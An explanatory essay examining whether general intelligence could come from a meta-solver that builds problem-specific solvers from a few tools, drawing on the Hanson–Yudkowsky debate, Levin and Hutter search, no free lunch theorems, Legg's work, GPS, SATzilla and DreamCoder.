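# Can general intelligence be built from a few reusable tools, and could such a system improve itself?

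## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can solve about as wide a range of problems as people can, including kinds that are new to it. People disagree about what such a system would have to contain. Some expect a few general methods, combined differently for different jobs, while others expect an enormous stock of special-purpose detail, built up field by field. The difference matters for forecasting because one laboratory might develop all of a few general methods, whereas a huge stock of detail would more likely accumulate across a whole economy.

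In October 2017 Dan Clemmensen, a reader of the internet forum LessWrong, suggested a way to accept the second view and still reach a conclusion close to the first. He granted that hard problems may well need their own complicated programs, but said a machine might learn to build them.

### The exchange of October 2017

Clemmensen was joining a debate about the future of AI that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had been having since 2008. The institute published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" refers to one small project's AI rapidly outgrowing the abilities of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's case for it rested mainly on recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the part of itself that makes improvements, so that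 later improvements are easier or larger. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he had argued that a process good at developing other processes, once applied to itself, should either stall or improve faster and faster. Hanson doubted that any single project could get so far ahead.

AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports that it won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. The result was announced on 18 October 2017 (*Truth From Zero?*, 2017). Two days later, the institute's website carried an essay by Yudkowsky, *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), which argued that the result supported his side. As he recalled Hanson's position, accumulated knowledge of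 each field and special-purpose components from many different companies would keep any one AI project from making rapid gains in several fields at once. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and that a single laboratory had achieved this with a simpler design than before. He granted that the program was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play (training in which a system produces its own experience by playing against itself or setting itself problems).

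Hanson answered on LessWrong the day after the essay appeared there. He accepted that an economy full of AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could beat everyone else over a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He pointed out that computer science already had many simple general tools. There are superhuman ways to sort lists, for example, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions out of simple parts such as matrix inversion. He argued that all these tools together had come nowhere near AGI, and that AlphaGo Zero was another such tool. When a reader pressed him on how much it proved, he said it took the number of tools from N to N + 1.

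Hanson's main point was that programmers mostly combine the tools they have, in arrangements so complex that managing the complexity becomes the main difficulty. Simple tools would therefore never be enough by themselves, and the team that found the "last" one would gain no decisive lead from it. He conceded that nobody could easily refute either his view or the opposite one.

Clemmensen's reply assumed Hanson was right that some set of simple tools can be combined to solve many of the problems that call for general intelligence, and that each problem needs its own complex solver. If so, a system that could produce the right solver from a problem and the rules for using the tools would be AGI. He thought such a system might be trainable in the way AlphaGo Zero was.

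As an illustration, Clemmensen said such a system should be able to work upward from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, to the rules of subatomic particles, then to nuclear physics and physical chemistry. He thought biochemistry would be harder and might need people to choose the intermediate goals. Another reader objected that Go is easy to simulate, while even atoms are hard to simulate well. Nuclear physics also can't be derived from quantum electrodynamics alone, because that theory leaves out the strong force, which holds nuclei together, though Clemmensen did say that a failed derivation might expose missing rules. The physics is the weakest part of his comment, but the idea of a solver-builder does not depend on it.

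### The proposal in clearer notation

Clemmensen wrote {T} for the tools, S(P) for the solver of a problem P, and S(S(P)) for the system that produces S(P). The last expression looks like one function applied twice, which is not what he meant, so a separate letter for the system that produces the solver would be clearer.

Let T be a set of tools, where a tool is a reusable method or component that does one kind of step in many different problems. Let P be a problem or a class of problems. The solver S_P is a procedure that solves P, usually by combining tools. The meta-solver M takes a problem and a set of tools and produces a solver:

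M(P, T) = S_P

The solver then does the ordinary work. Give it the particulars x of one case, and S_P(x) is the answer.

One example is building a timetable for a school with 40 teachers, 24 classes, 26 rooms and 30 periods a week, which means placing 720 lessons if every class is busy in every period. Several standard tools can help, none of them specific to schools. Sorting can put the lessons that are hardest to place first. Graph colouring can give different periods to any two lessons that share a teacher or a class. Tree search places a lesson, continues from there, and backtracks when it gets stuck. Local search swaps two lessons and keeps the swap if the timetable improves.

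The solver S_P is the whole program. It reads the staff list, works out which lessons conflict, places the awkward ones first, fills in the rest by tree search, and then improves the result by swapping lessons. It also includes many details specific to the school, such as chemistry needing the laboratory, one teacher coming in only from Tuesday to Thursday, and a preference for avoiding double mathematics on Friday afternoons. The same S_P can take next September's staff list as a new input x.

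At present a programmer usually does the job of M. The programmer turns the head teacher's wishes into conditions that can be tested by a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed solution is correct or scores how good it is. The programmer then chooses the tools, decides what order to run them in, and writes code for local facts that no tool covers. Finally, the programmer tries the draft on last year's data, finds out why it fails, and fixes it. An automatic M would have to do all of this, and do it again for the next problem, which might be planning delivery routes or diagnosing a faulty pump. More tools would not help much with stating the wishes precisely or working out why a draft failed.

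In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet formally described almost the same arrangement. His "intelligent system" generates a "skill program" for a task. The skill program responds to a situation, and a scoring function returns a score and some feedback. During training, the system generates a new skill program at each step. One of his examples is an engine (an M) that takes a puzzle from ARC, a collection of grid puzzles, and outputs a program (an S_P) that can handle further grids of the same puzzle.

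If M can produce a solver for any problem within the human range, then M gives us AGI almost by definition, because we can run M and then run the solver it builds. But this definition ignores the resources used. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts Yudkowsky's description of intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used, because if two agents get equal results, the one that needs far less computation seems more intelligent. Chollet also defines intelligence in terms of efficiency, as how efficiently a system picks up skill at tasks it was not prepared for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the objection that this approach may tie general intelligence too closely to one class of abstraction puzzle. The same worry applies to any M with a good record on one family of problems.

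### Three claims that can come apart

Enthusiasm for a solver-builder tends to run together three claims of very different strength.

1. Sufficiency: a finite T is enough for the problems that people solve.
2. Affordability: M can find S_P at a cost that somebody could pay.
3. Self-application: M can build a better M.

Clemmensen assumed that his tools solve "many" problems, which is a little weaker than assuming they are enough for general intelligence. He conjectured that the resources needed would be within reach. The idea that such a system could use its tools to improve itself comes from Yudkowsky's side of the older debate and does not appear in Clemmensen's comment.

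The claim that a set of tools is sufficient can be true but nearly trivial. Every program on an ordinary processor is a long sequence of instructions from a fixed list, so that list is sufficient for all existing software, but software is still hard to write. The more interesting hope is that a short list of powerful tools would be enough. That hope is still current. The introduction to a 2026 interview, *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch*, names search, learning from experience and self-play as "the primitives of intelligence".

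Even with a short list of tools, M may need too much time or compute to find the right program. Say the timetabling program is a chain of ten steps, each of them one of twenty tools. There are 20^10 such chains, about ten trillion, and at one test per second M would need more than 300,000 years to try them all. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a LessWrong essay, argues that random search eventually finds the right answer in any finite space, but far less efficiently than a method that exploits the structure of the space. To be practical, M must have some way of telling which chains are promising before it tries them.

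Suppose M has that ability and can build a timetabler or a route planner in an hour. Self-application might still fail, because meta-solvers take a long time to test. Checking one timetable takes a second, but testing each candidate meta-solver M′ means letting it build solvers for a fair sample of problems. At an hour per problem, a sample of a thousand would occupy one machine for about six weeks. Self-application might also fail because M may already be close to the best design it can reach.

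It is not obvious what "better" means here. *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) gives a strict test, in which system A is more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B completes and some others. If M′ gains the ability to handle routes but loses the ability to handle timetables, the test ranks neither version above the other.

A commenter on Hanson's post thought that a gap between general ability and self-improvement made no sense. The commenter argued that if human researchers can improve an AI, an AGI can too, and faster, because it doesn't sleep or get distracted. This is a fair argument if AI research counts among the problems that people solve, since affordability then implies at least the improvements that human researchers could have made. It doesn't apply to an M that can solve a wide range of problems but can't do AI research. It also doesn't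 show that improving M to M′ makes the next improvement easier or larger, which is necessary for self-improvement to be recursive in the sense that mattered to Yudkowsky.

### What "complex" can mean

Hanson's premise was that solvers are complex, and several readers asked him what he meant by "complex." Counting parts is not much use as a measure of complexity. One reader remarked that nobody cares that a bucket of water has about 6 × 10^26 hydrogen bonds.

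Complexity could mean designed complexity, the detail that people write into a system, which can be roughly measured by the length of the program. It could also mean learned complexity, the detail that a system acquires by training. People sometimes call a method complex to mean that it takes a lot of time, memory or energy to run.

The timetable shows that a program's length, the amount it has learned and its running time can vary independently. A program that tries every possible arrangement of 720 lessons fits on a page and has learned nothing, but it would never finish. A commercial timetabling package may contain hundreds of thousands of lines of hand-written code and produce its answer in about an hour. A well-trained neural network might need only a few pages of code and answer almost at once, with nearly all its detail in millions of learned numbers.

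Commenters discussed whether the detail a system learns should count toward its complexity. One pointed out that a blank network differs from the same network after millions of games of Go. Another warned that if training data counts for nothing, one could call any interpreter "the program" and any program its "data", which would make everything look simple. He proposed that data should add less complexity the simpler and easier to obtain it is, so self-play data would add the least.

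Much of Clemmensen's argument depends on this. Hanson was drawing on experience with software, where people have to write and manage the detail. If M can acquire the detail by training, the part that people write can stay short however intricate S_P is. The computation required is a separate issue. M needs it to search for a solver, and the school needs more, though one hopes a smaller amount, each time the solver runs.

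### Three pictures of general intelligence

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two ideas of what general intelligence might be, and a reader's comment on it splits them into three. The first is the compact picture, in which a single method with no specialised parts handles every task efficiently. The second is a fixed collection of special-purpose methods, with which a system can handle particular classes of task but little else. The third is a generator, a system that needs special-purpose methods but can make new ones as tasks arrive.

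The compact system uses the same tools on the school's timetable as it does on chess. The fixed collection can solve the school's problem only if it already includes a timetabler. If it doesn't, adding a program that chooses well among the existing solvers would not help. The generator builds a timetabler when given the problem.

People seem to combine inborn specialised methods with ones they develop during their lives. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* cites adults who can no longer tell faces apart after damage to one brain region but still recognise other objects, which suggests an inborn method for recognising faces. It also suggests that long practice at chess, typing or the piano may produce dedicated circuits that nobody inherits. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other tasks, such as reading braille. The essay tentatively concludes that human generality is mostly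 a procedure for generating narrow methods.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* is closer to the compact picture. It argues that human cognition is universally capable, meaning that people can in principle model any system if they use pen and paper to get around the limits of memory. That may be true, but it is a claim about the range of human thinking, and a good enough generator would have the same range.

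Clemmensen's M is a generator, so his proposal doesn't need a universal method that does every job directly. He accepts Hanson's point that solvers are complex and differ from problem to problem. Improving M would help with whatever problem comes next, while improving a timetabler helps only with timetables. In the comments on *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, its author added that such a gain would mostly help the system learn new fields faster, rather than make it more accurate in every field it already knows.

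Hanson could reply that building solvers is itself a hard problem, so by his own premise it needs a complex solver. M might then be more complex than any solver it builds, with details that took decades to write by hand. Clemmensen gave no argument that M would be simpler than the solvers. He only suggested that training could supply the detail.

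## Does a universal problem solver exist in theory, and what does it cost?

In theory, M can be very simple. In 1973 Leonid Levin, a Soviet mathematician, published a search method that takes only a few lines to describe and requires only a way to check an answer. No other method can be faster by more than a constant factor, but that constant may be so large that nobody could wait for the search to finish.

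Few people noticed the result at the time. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) attributes this to the excitement over the rest of the paper. Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that even Andrei Kolmogorov, the senior mathematician whose work had inspired the method, found it too abstract.

### Levin's universal search

The method works on problems where checking an answer is quick, even if finding one is slow. Given a fast function g and a target x, the task is to find some y for which g(y) = x. Factoring a large number is one example, because it is easy to multiply the factors back together. The school timetable is another, with y as the timetable and g as the verifier that looks for clashes. The search has three steps:

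1. List every possible program as a string of bits, in a code where no program is the beginning of another.
2. Run all the programs in parallel, giving a program of l bits a share 2^(−l) of the computer's time.
3. Whenever a program produces an output, check it with g, and stop at the first output that passes.

A two-bit program gets a quarter of the time, and a ten-bit program gets about a thousandth. The rule about the code keeps the shares from adding up to more than 1. For instance, if the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, their shares would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1.

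If some program of l bits, running alone, would find and check a correct answer in t steps, the search needs at most 2^l × t steps. This is because the program gets a 2^(−l) share of the search's steps, so it has run for t steps once the whole search has run for 2^l × t. The search may finish sooner if another program succeeds first.

A computer can't run infinitely many programs at once, but it can search through them in phases. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version in which phase i runs every program shorter than i bits for 2^(i−l) steps, where l is the program's length in bits. If no program succeeds, the next phase restarts them all and runs each for twice as many steps. This repetition multiplies the total running time by less than four.

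The factor 2^l, and therefore the search time, doubles with each extra bit in the solver's length. For a solver of 100 bits, which is only twelve or thirteen typed characters, the factor is about 1.3 × 10^30. Even if that solver could produce and check its answer in a millionth of a second, the search could take 4 × 10^16 years, roughly three million times the age of the universe.

The solver's length depends on which tools the language includes. If each of twenty tools is a single instruction, a chain of ten steps, each using one tool, takes about 43 bits to specify. The same program might take many thousands of bits in basic processor instructions. A good T can therefore save an enormous amount of searching, even though it doesn't add to what M could eventually find.

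Changing how the search divides its time among programs would also help. If a program that solves the problem in t steps gets a share w of the time, the search takes at most t/w steps, however w was chosen. If a learned guide gave the right 100-bit program a thousandth of the time, the slowdown factor would fall from 10^30 to 1,000.

Levin suspects that the constants need not be enormous. He points out that human brains evolved for moving through trees, yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must have efficient and fairly universal ways of guessing. He offers this as an impression, not a proof. He also says that such achievements are the collective work of many minds with a huge literature behind them. A mathematician who has absorbed that literature may need to find only a short program. Human success is therefore good evidence that search is practical when it can draw on a large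 stock of earlier methods, which Hanson could readily accept, but weaker evidence that search is practical when it starts from nothing.

Levin's search also falls short of what Clemmensen wanted because it returns an answer to only one case. The winning program might be a general timetabler, or it might just have this year's timetable written into it, so the search may have to start again when next September's staff list arrives. To produce a reusable S_P, M needs some basis for predicting that a program will work on cases it has not checked.

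### Hutter's algorithm

Marcus Hutter, then at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Switzerland, used mathematical proof for this. His algorithm also covers problems whose answers are slow to check. His example is matrix multiplication, where he knew of no faster way to verify a result than to redo the multiplication. Randomised checks can be faster, but they have a small chance of error.

The user supplies an exact specification of the problem, which may be a slow program that is known to be correct. Three processes then run side by side:

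- One process, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same result as the specification and takes at most t_p(x) steps on input x.
- Another 10% goes to calculating those time limits for the input at hand and keeping track of the program with the lowest limit.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the current favourite for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, with a switch to any better program that has turned up between runs.

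Hutter proved that the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

for every program p that has such a proof. The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. Calculating a time limit is usually very quick, so for large enough inputs the algorithm is about five times slower than the fastest program with a provable time limit. If there is a provably correct way to multiply n × n matrices in about n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm already multiplies large enough matrices almost that fast, although nobody has found the method.

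The enormous factor has moved into c_p, which is more than 40 × 2^(L+1) for a proof of L bits. A proof of 1,000 bits would fit in two lines of text, yet c_p would exceed 10^300 steps. The algorithm can save its list of proofs and run these steps only once, but even that is too many to be practical. Hutter admits that his bounds on the constants are "tremendous".

The need for proofs is also a serious restriction. Hutter says his theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, and much of the work on the school timetable was turning the head teacher's wishes into exact conditions. No one could specify "recognise this pupil's face" exactly enough to prove that a program does it.

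Hutter showed that a single program can be almost as short as the shortest provably correct one and still meet the speed limit above, so programs don't need to be long to be fast on sufficiently large inputs. Hanson's belief that good solvers must be complex could still hold for practical software, because schools have 720 lessons to place, far fewer than 10^300, and the detail in a real timetabler may be what makes it fast at that size.

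### No free lunch

Without a proof, M has to test programs on past cases, and success on those may not carry over to new ones. People often cite the "no free lunch" theorems to argue that no single method can do this well for all problems.

Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that any two search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. Here, a problem is any way of scoring a finite set of candidates. A search method chooses each candidate based on the scores of those already tried, and never tries the same one twice. Random search is one such method, so no such method does better than random search on this average.

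Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each is either good (1) or bad (0). This gives eight possible problems, from 000 to 111. A method may try two candidates, and it fails if both are bad. Trying A and then B fails on 000 and 001, and trying A and then C fails on 000 and 010. Waiting to see whether A is good before choosing between B and C doesn't help, because if A is bad, four problems remain, and B and C are each good in two of them.

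The tie breaks if some of the eight problems never occur:

| Problems that can occur | A then B fails on | A then C fails on |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| All except 010 and 101 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All except 001 and 110 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for a tie when all the problems are equally likely. The set of problems must be "closed under permutation", meaning that if it contains a problem, it also contains every problem made by shuffling that problem's scores among the candidates. A set that contains 100 but not 010 breaks this condition. Igel and Toussaint say the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

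Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that knowing real problems are not a uniform sample of all problems is not enough to choose a method. The method has to match the particular structure of the problems. For example, the last two rows of the table have the same amount of structure but favour opposite methods.

Wolpert's most striking example concerns cross-validation, the standard practice of comparing learning methods on data held back from training and keeping the one that performs best. Averaged over all possible problems, keeping the worst one works just as well. Wolpert doesn't recommend doing that, but he says the preference for cross-validation depends on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

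The theorem is also narrower than its reputation, because it treats the problem as a black box and counts how many candidates a method tries, not how much computation it uses. Wolpert and Macready explicitly exclude methods such as branch and bound, which use the scores of partial solutions. A timetabler that abandons a partial timetable as soon as two lessons clash can reject millions of complete timetables without trying any of them. It can do this because it has the rules, as M would for any problem that came with a written description.

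### Do real problems share a structure?

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) propose that real data share a specific property, low Kolmogorov complexity. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost every long string of bits is incompressible. At most one in 2^(k−1) can be shortened by k bits, so saving even 100 bits would be extremely unlikely with random data. Yet the labels in most of the image and table datasets they tested compress by far more than that, so short rules account for much of the pattern in those labels.

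They then looked for the same preference in neural networks. In one experiment, they turned each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays into a picture, with one pixel per column. The arrangement of the pixels meant nothing, but a small image-recognition network still learned to predict the labels well. In another, they gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

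This meets much of Wolpert's demand, because it identifies the structure and shows that a widely used kind of model matches it. But the match is an empirical finding, and the world could have been different. The datasets may also make the evidence look stronger than it is, since people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern. And a short description doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the rule, because a short program with a short key can produce encrypted text that looks random to anyone without the key.

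Goldblum and colleagues also asked whether a machine could take over the choice of method. They considered one that trains 100 million different models and keeps the one with the best score on 20,000 held-back examples. With so many candidates, luck could inflate the best score, but they calculate a more than 99% probability that the winner's error on new examples from the same source would be less than 3.4 percentage points above its error on the held-back ones.

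This is because the data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. By the same reasoning, 20,000 examples would be enough to choose among all 2^100 programs of 100 bits with a gap of less than 7 points. So M could recognise a good 100-bit solver from a modest number of tests. Most of the computation would go into finding it, because someone still has to run the candidates, and Goldblum and colleagues call their own procedure impractical even for 100 million of them.

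In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong called the no free lunch theorems uninteresting, because nobody needs a system that does well in every conceivable environment. He worried that some stronger obstacle might exist that would make a generalist always perform far worse than a specialist. He illustrated this with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, and took a system's power to be the product of its three scores. If systems scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take the same resources to build, their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialized system is the best choice.

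Armstrong made up the numbers to show that this could happen, not that it does. He also considered the obvious solution, a program that is very good at writing specialised programs, which is Clemmensen's M. He answered that a general ability to program might not exist, or might itself require general intelligence.

Wei Dai, a commenter, replied that people specialise successfully in chemical engineering, programming and hundreds of other fields that evolution never prepared them for. If specialists built from scratch were so much better, Wei Dai would expect evolution to have filled those niches with them. Armstrong thought evolution was a poor guide and pointed out that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised.

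As further evidence, Armstrong noted that by 2014 AI had beaten people at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without becoming any more general. Since then, according to Goldblum and colleagues, transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, have replaced the separate designs once used for language, vision and other tasks. Armstrong's obstacle may still exist for some combinations of skills, but nobody has proved that it does.

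### How complex must a general predictor be?

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) contains a theorem about whether a close relative of M must be complex, where complexity again means Kolmogorov complexity. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, studied programs that predict the next bit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake, and he allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

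Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n. The proof uses the fact that, for any predictor, we can build a sequence it always gets wrong by making each bit the opposite of its guess. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 fails on 1111…, and one that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat fails on 1010….

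A program can print such a sequence using the predictor plus a short instruction to flip each guess, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor, where c is a small constant. If the predictor's complexity were less than n − c bits, the sequence would be one of those the predictor was supposed to learn, yet it gets every bit wrong.

Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits and bases its predictions on one that matches the sequence so far. Some of those programs eventually stop producing bits, so the predictor must include the number that will keep going. That number, which no general procedure can calculate, makes up nearly all of the predictor's extra length. The complexity that the theorem requires is therefore very different from the accumulated know-how of many industries that Hanson had in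 mind.

The theorem still allows a simple predictor to handle many real-world problems. Legg showed that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, a limit that soon exceeds what any computer could do. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute therefore require a complex predictor. But the simple predictor again needs a huge amount of computation. After seeing 100 bits, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or about 10^61 steps for a single guess.

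The theorem also doesn't set a minimum on how much code people must write, since a short program can acquire the complexity it needs from outside data, such as a library. Self-play without outside data adds almost no complexity in Legg's sense except that of the random numbers it uses, because the finished system can be reproduced from a short program, those random numbers and the number of training steps. Self-play can still save an immense amount of computing later, which his measure doesn't include.

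### What the theorems settle

Theory almost entirely supports Clemmensen's claim of sufficiency. A processor's fixed list of instructions is already a sufficient T, and Levin's search will find a working program if there is a quick way to check solutions. Hutter's algorithm extends this to problems with an exact specification, but neither result covers problems that nobody has managed to state.

The theorems show how little brute force can contribute, but not whether a universal solver is practical to run. A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second performs about 2^85 in a year. If running and checking the right solver takes a million steps, a year of blind search can cover programs of about 65 bits, the length of eight typed characters. A computer a thousand times faster adds only ten bits. The rest of any serious solver has to come from tools that shorten its code, a guide that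 directs the search, or data.

Universal search in a sense already includes every improvement to itself. Hutter makes this point about a cruder version that gives one program every second step, the next program every fourth step, and so on. The version that works in phases is one of those programs, so the crude version runs it anyway and can be slower by only a constant factor. The same is true of any better meta-solver M′. But a constant factor of 10^30 would make a machine useless in practice, so M′ may still be a large practical improvement.

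Nobody knows whether such improvements can continue forever. Levin asks whether every algorithm for a problem such as colouring a graph with three colours can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of cases, or whether there is a perfect algorithm that can't. Even if another tenfold speedup always exists, finding it may take more time than it saves.

Proof won't always help M recognise a better successor either. Legg showed that above some level of complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to that level. He concluded that research on very general predictors must eventually become mostly experimental. This is a problem for designs such as the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving the change worthwhile, though it might still work by proving much smaller gains.

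## How far can a few tools be combined?

Blind search over chains of tools becomes impractical at around ten steps. With twenty tools, there are about ten trillion possible ten-step chains. A computer that tests a million chains a second would need 118 days to try them all, and about 130 years to try every twelve-step chain. Faster hardware helps very little, since each extra step multiplies the work by twenty.

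One remedy is a learned guide that predicts the next tool from the problem. Suppose the guide gives the right tool a probability of one half at every step. A ten-step chain drawn from its predictions is then right once in 2^10 times, so M needs about 1,000 tries, which take a thousandth of a second. The guide can therefore be wrong half the time, but it has to give the right tool a reasonable probability at every step. If that probability is one in a thousand at one step and one half at the other nine, M needs about half a million tries.

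Another remedy is library learning, which means storing a useful combination of tools as a new tool. Suppose five consecutive steps of the solution form a chain that also works in other problems. With that chain as a 21st tool, the solution has only six steps, and 21^6 is about 86 million, so M can try every candidate in under a minute and a half. But every stored tool adds an option at each step. A 21st tool that the solution doesn't use increases the number of ten-step chains by 63%. Still, M could store 127 new chains, only one of them useful, and have slightly fewer candidates to search than it started with.

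Both remedies rely on problems sharing parts, because a guide learns from problems that M has already solved, and a stored chain is useful only if it comes up again. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) argues that no system can learn every composite task from scratch, because the number of such tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps. A system has to learn the simple skills and then how to join them. Researchers have been trying to build such systems since the 1950s.

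### The General Problem Solver

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS). They hand-designed its method for choosing each step, means-ends analysis. GPS compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked in a table for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation couldn't be applied yet, GPS set a new goal of reaching a state where it could.

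For example, one of GPS's logic problems was to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS first swapped the two halves because R was on the wrong side. The left half then contained "implies" where the goal had "or". A trace in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows that GPS dropped one rule because it led to a subgoal no easier than an earlier one, then used another to produce "(P or Q) and R". Swapping P and Q completed the three-step solution, with only one false start in this part of the trace.

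*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes how the program kept its general part separate from everything specific to one field. The general part, which took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, dealt only with objects, operations and differences in the abstract. A "task environment" supplied the details of each field. The one for logic took 2,100 words, and the one for missionaries and cannibals, a puzzle about ferrying people across a river safely, took 900. Only these two were complete in this version. The guide lists about twenty items to consider when adding a third, including routines for comparing two objects and the table that connects differences to operations.

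GPS never solved practical problems. It was supposed to be general, but most of the guidance for its search came from the task environment, which a person had to write anew for each field. The programmer was therefore still doing a large part of M's work. Means-ends analysis also works best when removing one difference doesn't bring back another. In a school timetable, however, moving a chemistry lesson into the laboratory may create a clash for its teacher, and fixing that may create two more. When the differences stop being a good guide, the search grows as fast as the arithmetic above suggests.

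This history fits Hanson's view fairly well. A short general method existed by the early 1960s, and the remaining work was in the particulars. But Newell mentioned some first steps toward automating that work with a separate program, the Heuristic Coder, which was meant to write programs in the same style.

### Choosing among finished solvers

A less ambitious approach is to leave the solvers as they are and learn which one to use. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice gave this "algorithm selection problem" its standard form, which is to measure some features of each case and use them to pick the algorithm that will perform best on it.

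The best-known success is in Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Many practical problems can be written this way. School timetabling, for instance, becomes a formula with one variable for each possible placement of each lesson. No SAT solver is best on all formulas, so *SATzilla* (Xu, Frank Hutter and colleagues, 2011) chooses among existing solvers for each formula. It learns from a sample of formulas to predict how long each solver will need, based on features of the formula, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. In the 2007 SAT Competition it won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze.

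Choosing a solver for each formula can save a lot of time when the solvers have different strengths. If solver A takes one second on half of the formulas and 1,000 seconds on the other half, and solver B does the reverse, each averages about 500 seconds. Always choosing the faster solver reduces the average to one second, and choosing it nine times in ten reduces the average to about 100 seconds.

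The chooser can be simple. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) describes SATzilla as hard to understand and modify, and presents a replacement based on the nearest-neighbours method, which picks a solver by how each one performed on the most similar formulas in its records. The paper reports that the replacement is also more efficient than SATzilla. Nearly all the complexity in such a system is therefore in the solvers, which people wrote over many years.

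This also limits the approach, because a portfolio is still a fixed collection of solvers. SATzilla supports one part of Clemmensen's proposal, that a machine can learn from past results alone to match problems with methods. But SATzilla chooses a solver once per formula, while M would have to make a similar choice at every step of a chain.

### DreamCoder and its growing library

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that uses both of the remedies described above. A typical problem for DreamCoder is a handful of examples, such as some lists of numbers before and after sorting, and the solver is a short program that reproduces them. The system works through a set of training problems in repeated cycles of three phases:

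1. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve the problems. A neural network ranks the candidates, and the system tries the most probable ones first.
2. In the first "sleep" phase, abstraction, it looks for pieces of code that its solutions have in common. It stores a piece as a new function if this makes the library and the solutions shorter in total.
3. In the second, dreaming, it puts library functions together at random to create new problems, solves them, and trains the network on the results. Half of the network's training comes from these dreams and half from real problems.

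Abstraction is hard because the part that programs have in common is often hidden. In a very basic language, a program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number may not look alike. Their shared pattern, "do this to every element", appears only after some rewriting, and even these two small programs have about 10^14 possible rewritings. Ellis and colleagues found a compact way to represent them all, so their system can search them in minutes.

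Sorting shows how the library builds up. DreamCoder first learned a function that keeps only the elements that pass some test. It used that function to build one that finds the largest number in a list, and used the second function to build a third that finds the nth largest. It then sorted a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The finished program makes five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program takes 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

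DreamCoder was also tested on 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." Before training, it solved 3.7% of them within ten minutes each. After training on 128 other problems, it solved 79.6%, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. When allowed an hour and eight processors per problem, as in the competition, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best competitor's 82.4%. The competition supplied a different hand-made set of functions for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one library it had learned itself.

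The library and the guide both mattered. When Ellis and colleagues removed either abstraction or dreaming, the system solved fewer new problems in every field they compared. The difference was greatest in drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, where the full system solved nearly every problem and no reduced version or rival method solved more than 60%. Systems with deeper libraries, in which new functions call older ones that call still older ones, also tended to solve more problems.

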